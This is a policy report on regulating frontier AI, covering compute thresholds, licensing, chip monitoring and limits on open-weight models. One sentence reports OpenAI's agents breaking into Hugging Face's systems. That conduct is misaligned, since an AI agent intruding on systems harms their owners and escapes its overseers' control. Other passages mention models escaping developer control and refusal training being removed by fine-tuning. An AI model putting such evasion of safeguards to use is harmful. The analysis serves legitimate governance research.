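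A developer can pressure a government in two main ways. It can move, or threaten to move, its offices or training runs. Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that AI companies could generally relocate easily, and that national rules might therefore lead states to compete for them instead of making development more responsible. The developer can also stay and withhold a product from the strict jurisdiction. Google, for instance, opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but to the European Union only in July, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions.

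It is easier for companies to threaten to leave than to do so. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI rules, but a few days later he said it had no plans to go. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for technology companies, 43 percent of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But the survey also pointed to shortages of capital and specialist staff, which lighter AI rules would not fix.

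Frontier training has probably become harder to move abroad since 2019, because it now needs enormous data centres and the power to run them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. A developer that left the United States to escape a cap would need to find enough chips elsewhere. But if a small country without such data centres adopts strict rules, the next investment may simply go to another country.

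Strict rules can also spread. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies adopting EU rules worldwide because they want to sell in Europe and find it cheaper to make one product than two. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, for example, Apple put them on iPhones everywhere. Bradford argues that this effect occurs only if the market is too large to abandon, its regulators can enforce strict rules, the rules apply to something that cannot easily move (such as consumers), and the company cannot cheaply make a separate version for that market.

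AI meets some of these conditions. A rule that applies to everyone who sells in Europe is harder to escape than one that applies only to training done there, because a developer can move its training but not its customers. Training is also expensive, so a developer would rather not train a second model for one region. If the EU required a certain test during training, the developer might well run it on the one model it sells worldwide. Rules about how a chatbot answers are easier to confine to one region, because the company can change settings or filters there.

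The effect probably works much better for safeguards than for restriction. A developer may accept documentation and testing requirements to keep its European customers. To comply with a cap on training compute, it would have to give up frontier models in every market for the sake of one, so it would be more likely to withhold its best models from Europe and keep building them. The EU has also made concessions on its own rules to stay competitive, despite the size of its market. The United States would have more leverage if it imposed a cap, because it has a huge market and most of the leading developers.

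### Whether racing is worth it

All of these models start from the belief that leading is valuable and that restraint means losing the lead. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a state that wants to reach AGI first should prioritize avoiding rules that slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitors, as the United States tries to do with export controls.

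American politicians openly make this argument. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". That January, President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. Roussel and colleagues cite Biden's order as one sign that governments were taking the danger more seriously, but do not discuss its repeal.

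Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying doctrine that states should win the competition first and add safety rules afterwards. He finds a narrower version in China, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI before they took effect, but kept security assessments and political controls on content. China's internal debates are too opaque to show whether competition was the reason. Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and also warned of its "unprecedented risks", so official statements alone do not show how he weighs the two.

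Abiri rejects the doctrine even on grounds of national security. His paper's title refers to all states becoming less safe when every one of them follows it. He tests three beliefs behind the doctrine: that a lead will last, that oversight delays development enough to matter, and that developing advanced AI first makes a state safer.

He cites Stanford's AI Index on whether leads last. On a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Researchers change employers, developers publish their models, and the cost of matching an earlier system falls quickly, all of which help rivals catch up. The figures may exaggerate the convergence, because strong models score close together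 once a test becomes easy for them. They are also old, but Amodei's 2026 estimate that the American lead is usually under a year also suggests a narrow gap.

In the two-state game, a shorter lead lowers the value of leading alone. If leading alone is worth 7 instead of 10, racing alone at C = 3 yields 4, less than the 5 from joint restraint. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma without any increase in fear.

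Defenders of racing can reply that a few months might be decisive if the leading system could speed up its own improvement or disable a rival's defences. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year of superiority brought such a benefit. If rivals can catch up by imitation within months, a leader that stops alone for years will fall behind.

Askell and colleagues note that companies could instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, with no final system that decides the winner. Falling behind would then be less disastrous because a state could catch up later, and repeated rounds would give competitors time to build trust. They would still feel pressure to hurry whenever the gap between them was small. Researchers cannot yet tell which kind of race this is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND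 and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous part.

On the third belief, Abiri argues that racing spreads the dangers it is supposed to guard against. Models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons soon reach adversaries too, and a state in a hurry may deploy a system it cannot control. These dangers raise C in the game. The usual reply is that a rival will build such systems anyway, so a state is safer if it has them too. This reasoning is sound if the state is sure its rival will race, but it doesn't show that the state should reject a joint limit.

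The evidence that safety rules slow development only slightly is weaker. Abiri relies heavily on evidence from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorise a product by 40 percent for firms in its supervised testing scheme. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. Abiri also cites Bradford's view that shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy explain Europe's technology gap better than its digital regulation does. He concedes that badly designed rules can be very expensive, and gives the Dodd-Frank banking law as an example.

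These cases show that a well-funded regulator can work faster than a poorly funded one, but not that oversight causes no delay. Ten months is still longer than most leads in AI. In one of Abiri's own examples, a mandatory security assessment reportedly held back the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Safety testing that runs alongside development could cause far less delay, and his argument is reasonable for safeguards of that kind. It does not apply to a cap or a pause, because those measures are meant to slow development.

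## How a limit on training compute would work

A rule to slow development has to define which training runs it covers, and officials need a way to learn of those runs before they finish. Most designs borrow from aviation, medicine and other industries where a company already needs permission to do something dangerous.

### Licences and approvals

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described two points at which a government could require a licence for a frontier model. Under a deployment licence, the developer may build the model but needs permission to offer it widely, as with a new drug. A deployment licence might not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally first. A development licence would apply before training starts, and the developer might have to show that it can protect the weights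 from theft and has assessed the risks of the planned run.

Some laws already license research. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the highest-risk AI activities, and only if other rules seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

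*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a full procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It describes a hypothetical federal AI regulator that would have to do six things.

The regulator first defines the procedure's scope, which is any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. No model had passed this threshold at the time. The count includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and the fine-tuning that follows. The regulator may also apply the procedure to a model slightly below the threshold, or to one with an unusual design.

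Once a government sets a limit, it has to learn of each planned training run. While still designing a model, developers would report how much compute they intend to use. A company could lie, but spending on this scale is hard to hide. Some later proposals would also require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers.

The developer then applies for permission to train, describing the model, its data, the number of operations and the precautions it will take. It also forecasts how the model will perform at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. The regulator uses these forecasts to set the precautions. Forecasting too high makes the developer pay for precautions it doesn't need, and forecasting too low risks a pause in training.

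A board of independent experts and officials approves or refuses the training run. During training, the regulator draws up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that each one is met. After those experiments, the board decides whether to allow the release, and can attach conditions to it.

Officials inspect throughout, comparing the checkpoints with the forecasts. Anderljung and colleagues would also let them demand documents, visit sites and order audits. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator recall a model after release, as the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024, though a recall could work only for a closed model.

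The last step is punishment. Anderljung and colleagues suggested naming offenders publicly, fining them and revoking their licences. Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is much harsher, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

A cap is simpler to run than an approval process. The regulator only has to count operations, because no evidence of safety would entitle a developer to exceed the limit. Under an approval process, somebody has to judge whether the model is safe, and *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them. The regulator might therefore approve nearly everything because developers submitted a lot of paperwork, or refuse nearly everything, in which case the approval process would work as a cap.

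### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

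For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, the estimate is 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That model uses all its parameters for every token, but many newer models are "mixtures of experts", in which only part of the network processes each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses 32 billion out of about a trillion.

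| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Of these models, only Llama used more than 10^25 operations of training compute, the threshold in the EU AI Act. Yet V3, released five months later and trained with less than a tenth of the compute, beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A rule based on total parameters would do no better, since Kimi K2 has more than twice as many as Llama.

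The formula covers only the main training run and leaves out abandoned experiments and most later training. A regulator can check the figure a developer reports against the hardware the developer used. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of comparison, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations.

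Proposals since 2024 set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a figure. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* (both 2025) would require a licence for training above 10^25 operations and prohibit it above 10^27. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would prohibit training above 10^25. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the strictest, and would require monitoring above 10^22 and prohibit training above 10^24. A ban above 10^25 would have stopped Llama 3.1 in 2024, and one above 10^24 would also have stopped DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

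### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Certified Safe* gives an early example: Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a broad test of knowledge. A threshold that covers every dangerous model today may therefore miss equally dangerous ones in a few years.

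How quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. The estimates probably differ partly because some researchers count only better training methods, while others also count better data and later training. The table applies both rates to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

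| Time from now | Compute needed if efficiency rises 3 times a year | Compute needed if it rises 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the slower rate, a regulator would have to divide its threshold by ten about every two years to keep covering the same capability. At the faster rate, 60-fold a year, it would have to do so every seven months, and after three years a single H100 could in principle complete the whole training run in about two weeks. Efficiency seems very unlikely to improve that fast for three years in a row, but even the slower rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

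A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the compute used for training had been growing more than fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest runs would be at least 16 times bigger after two years, and many companies would cross a threshold that once applied to only a few. The regulator would then have reason to lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous capabilities, but also to raise it to keep the number of applications manageable.

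Sara Hooker, one of Anderljung's co-authors in 2023, later called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts. One answer is to let officials change the threshold. The Sanders and Casar bill would give a new department authority over a "rolling" threshold, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. This solves the legal problem of an outdated threshold, but lowering it would still require monitoring smaller groups of chips.

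The other answer is to slow the gains in efficiency. *The Closing Window* says governments would need some limits on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. It suggests tracking the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be far more intrusive than counting operations, and researchers could move to countries that refused to take part.

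### Compute spent outside the main run

Developers also improve models after pre-training, for instance by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. They could easily get around a threshold that ignored this work. *Certified Safe* adds fine-tuning to the total. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, so including it hardly changes the total. The strictest draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training after pre-training.

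Inference compute, the compute used when a model is run, is harder to include. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and a program selects the best one. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can use much more compute per answer. None of the existing threshold rules that the paper examines attaches any duty to inference.

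*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with a weight. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would score the same if it used a hundred times as much compute per answer. A regulator could not rely on that score before training, because users decide later how long to run the model. This may matter less if dangerous results need a great deal of inference compute. *The Closing Window* points out that only large data centres may then be able to supply it, and the state would already be monitoring those.

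Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model may stay under the threshold while keeping much of the larger one's ability. Regulators could add the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total, but they would have to know which larger model the developer had used, and it might be a competitor's model that is available to any paying customer.

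### Why large runs are hard to hide

Governments could enforce a compute threshold mainly because large training runs need a lot of specialised equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A government with access to these companies' records could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. In 2026 an article in Just Security, an American journal on law and security, called this supply chain "a chokepoint governments can actually grip" and proposed licensing training runs above set thresholds.

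Large data centres are also easy to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal power, uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one open test, a detection program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find depends on this single study, and that an owner who tries to conceal a site might be able to hide one several times larger. Small sites are harder to spot, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

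The smallest site that can be detected limits how low a threshold can usefully go. At the rate given earlier, 10,000 H100s take a month to reach 10^25 operations, so a developer breaking a limit at that level would need either a fairly visible site or much longer than a month. Reaching 10^24 in a month would take only 1,000 chips, and satellites may well miss a site of that size.

The research group Epoch AI used records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Within its own borders, a government has more evidence, including building permits, electricity bills, tax records and employees willing to report their company. It is therefore easier for a government to enforce a limit on domestic developers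 than for rival states to check each other's compliance.

### What would end this visibility

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. States' refusal to accept inspections, for example, is reversible because leaders can change their minds. A wide spread of untracked chips would be difficult to reverse, and efficiency gains would be almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a method.

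Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, would weaken a limit without reducing the compute needed. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes networks of paid participants who would train a model together over ordinary internet connections and each own a share of it. No single participant could switch the model off. At the time, the largest demonstration Long cited of splitting a language model across slow connections used a model with a billion parameters, and no system had shown all the necessary features at frontier scale. Long, who works for a company that develops the method, believes it would reduce risk overall by making development more transparent. *The Closing Window* takes the opposite view, and reports that frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing better techniques in 2026. Because such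 a network recruits strangers, a government might find it easily but still be unable to stop it.

Training a dangerous model would make later restrictions harder to enforce. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive, and no state can currently prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor the small groups of chips that could run the model as well as the large ones that could train it. If the model could do AI research, limits on human researchers would also become much less effective.

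Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise the other points of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early, though the same reasoning could support early action on almost any technology with uncertain dangers. MIRI has also long campaigned for a halt. But most of the paper's current recommendations are modest: registering chips, requiring them to report their location, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. A government unsure whether it will ever want a limit could adopt these measures without giving up much.

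### Other ways to set the threshold

Capability is closer to what governments worry about. The Sanders and Casar bill uses it to define superintelligence, and its ban also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. But developers can measure a capability only once a model has it, which is too late for a rule about whether to train the model. The tests are also unreliable. *The Closing Window* warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. The checkpoint forecasts in *Certified Safe* are meant to get around the timing problem, but they would fail if an ability appeared suddenly.

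A law can also refer directly to expected harm. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This test doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve, but it requires the government to show that a catastrophe is imminent, so uncertainty about a training run's outcome wouldn't be enough to stop it.

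A company's revenue is easy to check from published accounts, and a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities. California's SB 53, for instance, applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue measures past sales, so a laboratory with rich investors and no product could train a frontier model and still fall below the threshold.

Spending on the training run is a better guide to the developer's ambitions, but a spending threshold would also become outdated. A fixed sum buys more compute each year as chips improve, and each unit of compute achieves more, so a $100 million threshold would exempt increasingly capable models unless officials kept lowering it. Companies could also dispute whether to count failed experiments or the market price of chips they already own.

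Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also limit the speed of a developer's hardware, to 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second, the peak speed of about 10,000 or 100,000 H100 chips. Inspectors could count the chips without knowing what the chips were being used for. The limit would apply to both training and inference, so it would also restrict a company that only wanted to serve more customers with an existing model.

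Regulators can combine these triggers, using compute, spending or revenue to determine which developers must apply, and capability tests to decide what those developers may do. *Certified Safe* uses compute as a filter so that regulators don't have to examine thousands of harmless models. If the regulator refuses approval only after training, the developer may have to write off hundreds of millions of dollars, and will fight the refusal hard. A refusal before training would cost the developer much less, but the regulator would have only forecasts to justify it.

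## Why open-weight models are harder to restrict

Nobody can recall published weights, so a state that wants to restrict an open-weight model has to act before release. It gains less by acting if someone in another country would soon publish an equivalent model.

### What publication changes

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the controls a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, filter out dangerous requests, ban the users who make them, fix weaknesses and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. A developer can't do any of this once someone is running a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer.

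Other protections are part of the model itself. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo this with further training. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says this takes little money or effort and can even happen by accident. A company that adapts a model to its own data may weaken the safeguards without noticing, because standard tests often miss the change. Legal terms don't help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

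The developer may also be outside the regulator's reach. An American agency cannot make a company in Beijing test its model or delay a release. It could order an American website to stop hosting the model's files, or American businesses to stop using them. But a criminal with a private copy would ignore the order, so rules that apply after release mostly affect the people least likely to misuse the model.

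### What a regulator can know before release

A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release can ask for the developer's test results and run its own tests. Since users can remove the safeguards, the regulator needs to know what the model can do without them. It also needs to compare the model with the open models and search engines people already have, because blocking a model that adds little to these would achieve little.

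CFG recommends the safety case, a format AISI has developed. In a safety case, the developer makes precise claims about the model's safety, gives evidence for each, and explains how the evidence supports the conclusion that the model meets a set standard. An outside expert can then challenge a particular claim instead of judging the whole model.

Closed models can supply further evidence because they usually reach a new capability first. By the time an open model catches up, closed developers may have several months of records of what people tried to do with that capability and how often they succeeded. But the regulator would see these records only if companies had to share them, and the records would cover misuse under safeguards that an open model lacks.

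No test before release can cover everything that users might later do with an open-weight model, such as training it on new data, connecting it to other software or letting it reason for longer. If a regulator wrongly approves a closed model, it can order changes afterwards, but it cannot undo the release of an open one. A wrong refusal is easier to correct, because the developer can still publish the weights later. This is a reason to delay doubtful cases, although businesses and researchers cannot use the model in the meantime.

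### How far open models lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had taken an average of three months to catch up with the best closed ones since January 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

For each day in the 2026 analysis, Epoch looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It used a generous rule, counting the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated statistical samples. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

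The true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public ones. Developers of closed models also sometimes withhold their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that outside hosts may run open models badly, which would lower their scores on private tests and make the gap look larger than it is.

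AISI tested only cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders that well-protected real networks have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a cyber estimate for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model.

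| Who measured | Open models covered | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

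The general lag grew slightly while the cyber lag that AISI measured shrank, but the tests differ too much to show a common trend. The cyber figures don't cover biology or other dangerous fields, and they don't show that open models will keep up. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

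### What a restriction on open models could delay

Suppose a closed American model acquires a dangerous skill in January. An American company would publish an open model with the same skill in March, and a Chinese company would publish one in June. If the United States forbids the American release, the skill becomes widely available in June instead of March. If the American company would not have been ready until August, the ban causes no delay, because people can already download the Chinese model by then.

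The second case is closer to the situation in late 2026. The leading open models for cyber skills, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are both Chinese. A limit on American open models alone would therefore do little at present to keep the most advanced of these skills from attackers. It would delay attackers for longer only if China, and any other state with capable developers, imposed a similar limit.

A restriction that covered only closed models would weaken within months if open models were free to pass the same level. Policing data centres would then help less, because people can eventually run equivalent models at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

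Even an unplanned lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same capabilities without safeguards. Epoch tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Shipping updates faster would reduce this danger whether or not any government restricted the model.

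### The arguments about openness

Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. But the comparison with ordinary open-source software is imperfect. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can send users a corrected version. A model's developer can also publish a better version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

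Companies value open models because they can adapt them, keep their data private and rely on the model not changing. Open models also let small firms compete without depending on a few large suppliers, and several hosts can offer the same model, which pushes down the price. The overall economic benefit is uncertain. CFG cites an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but it found little direct evidence for AI models.

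States also have an interest in openness, because a country's developers gain influence over tools and technical standards abroad when foreign companies and universities build on their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese models the global default for open-weight AI and raises the concern that they come from firms subject to Beijing's content rules. Customers who want to run a model on their own machines cannot easily replace these models with a closed American one.

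People who favour limits stress that a release cannot be undone and that attackers benefit too. Amodei has argued that sufficiently capable open models could help people use public information to develop biological weapons. Attacks can also cost less with open models. A long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

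Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that such systems can fend off millions of attacks. A critic in the same article answered that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. Both could be right, since a technology company can start using a new model much faster than most potential victims of an attack can.

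CFG concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. That record is reassuring about the models people have used so far, but less so about much more capable ones. Many of the most vocal participants in the debate also have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, while Nvidia, a prominent advocate of openness, sells more chips if many companies run their own models.

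### Would limits hand the field to Chinese developers?

Opponents of restriction argue that if the United States limited its own open models, customers would turn to Chinese ones. Many probably would, rather than choose a closed American model. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies cited performance, cost, speed and flexibility as their reasons. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

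But this shift happened without any American limit on open release. In August 2026, 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure is a poor guide to the whole market because it excludes companies that run models on their own servers or buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, it shows that leaving American developers free to publish was not enough to win these customers.

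The effect of a limit would depend on which models it covered. A ban on all open release would remove American alternatives such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, and would leave the market largely to Chinese firms. A limit only on models with exceptional skill in areas such as cyberattack or biology would not affect most current products. It would start to hurt American developers once Chinese companies published models above the skill threshold, which at the measured rates could happen within months of the best closed models passing it.

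The harm from relying on Chinese models is also uncertain. Uren finds the congressional report vague about specific security risks, though he takes seriously the danger that American laboratories will lose to cheaper rivals. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new models, but it could not take back the ones American firms have already downloaded. The argument is therefore strong against a broad ban by one country but much weaker against a narrow limit that other countries also adopt.

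### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models that President Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order. The agency advised against restricting open weights at that time because it thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence of risks, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access. The agency assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to that of closed models and existing technology.

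President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open release but left the decision to developers. It argued that American open models could become global standards in business and research, and called for giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power.

The administration kept to this when it set up its voluntary review of frontier models in 2026. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the government asks for early access only to closed American models with leading cyber skills. The framework also says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the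 review to open models.

Exempting open-weight models from government review is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. The exemption makes little difference while the most capable American models are closed, but it would matter much more if an American developer published the weights of a frontier model. The EU, by contrast, applies its duties for systemic-risk models to open-source ones too.

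In November a White House official repeated the administration's "strong support" for open-weight models (HuffPost, *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had written a letter against "premature restrictions" earlier in the year. Microsoft and Palantir also signed it, but Anthropic did not. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

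The US government has been more willing to discourage the use of Chinese open models. Officials considered making companies disclose their use but had not restricted the models or punished their developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Republican chairs of two House committees wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using the models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). These measures mostly concern dependence on a rival, and none would stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

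### Releasing models in tiers

CFG's *Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle course in which a model's openness depends on evidence of its safety. The proposal responds to inconsistent precautions among AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks, with few precautions. Those benchmarks do not directly measure weapons risk, so the models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard existed for comparing their risks.

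Under the proposal, most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, the developer could let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with health data. For wider use, the developer could offer a sandbox, a controlled environment where people use the model without receiving its weights. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

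Government safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Developers would work on safeguards that are hard to remove, or on ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. If these techniques became reliable, more capable models could move to an open tier. CFG describes them as early-stage, so a regulator could not yet rely on them.

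Tiered release becomes a restriction if the law forbids developers to publish a model until an authority has assigned it to an open tier. Its weakest point is the tier for approved researchers, since one leaked copy would make the model as widely available as a public release would. Having researchers use the model in a sandbox avoids this risk but prevents some of the research they want the weights for. Foreign developers could also ignore the tiers, which is why CFG wants safety institutes in different countries to agree on common standards.

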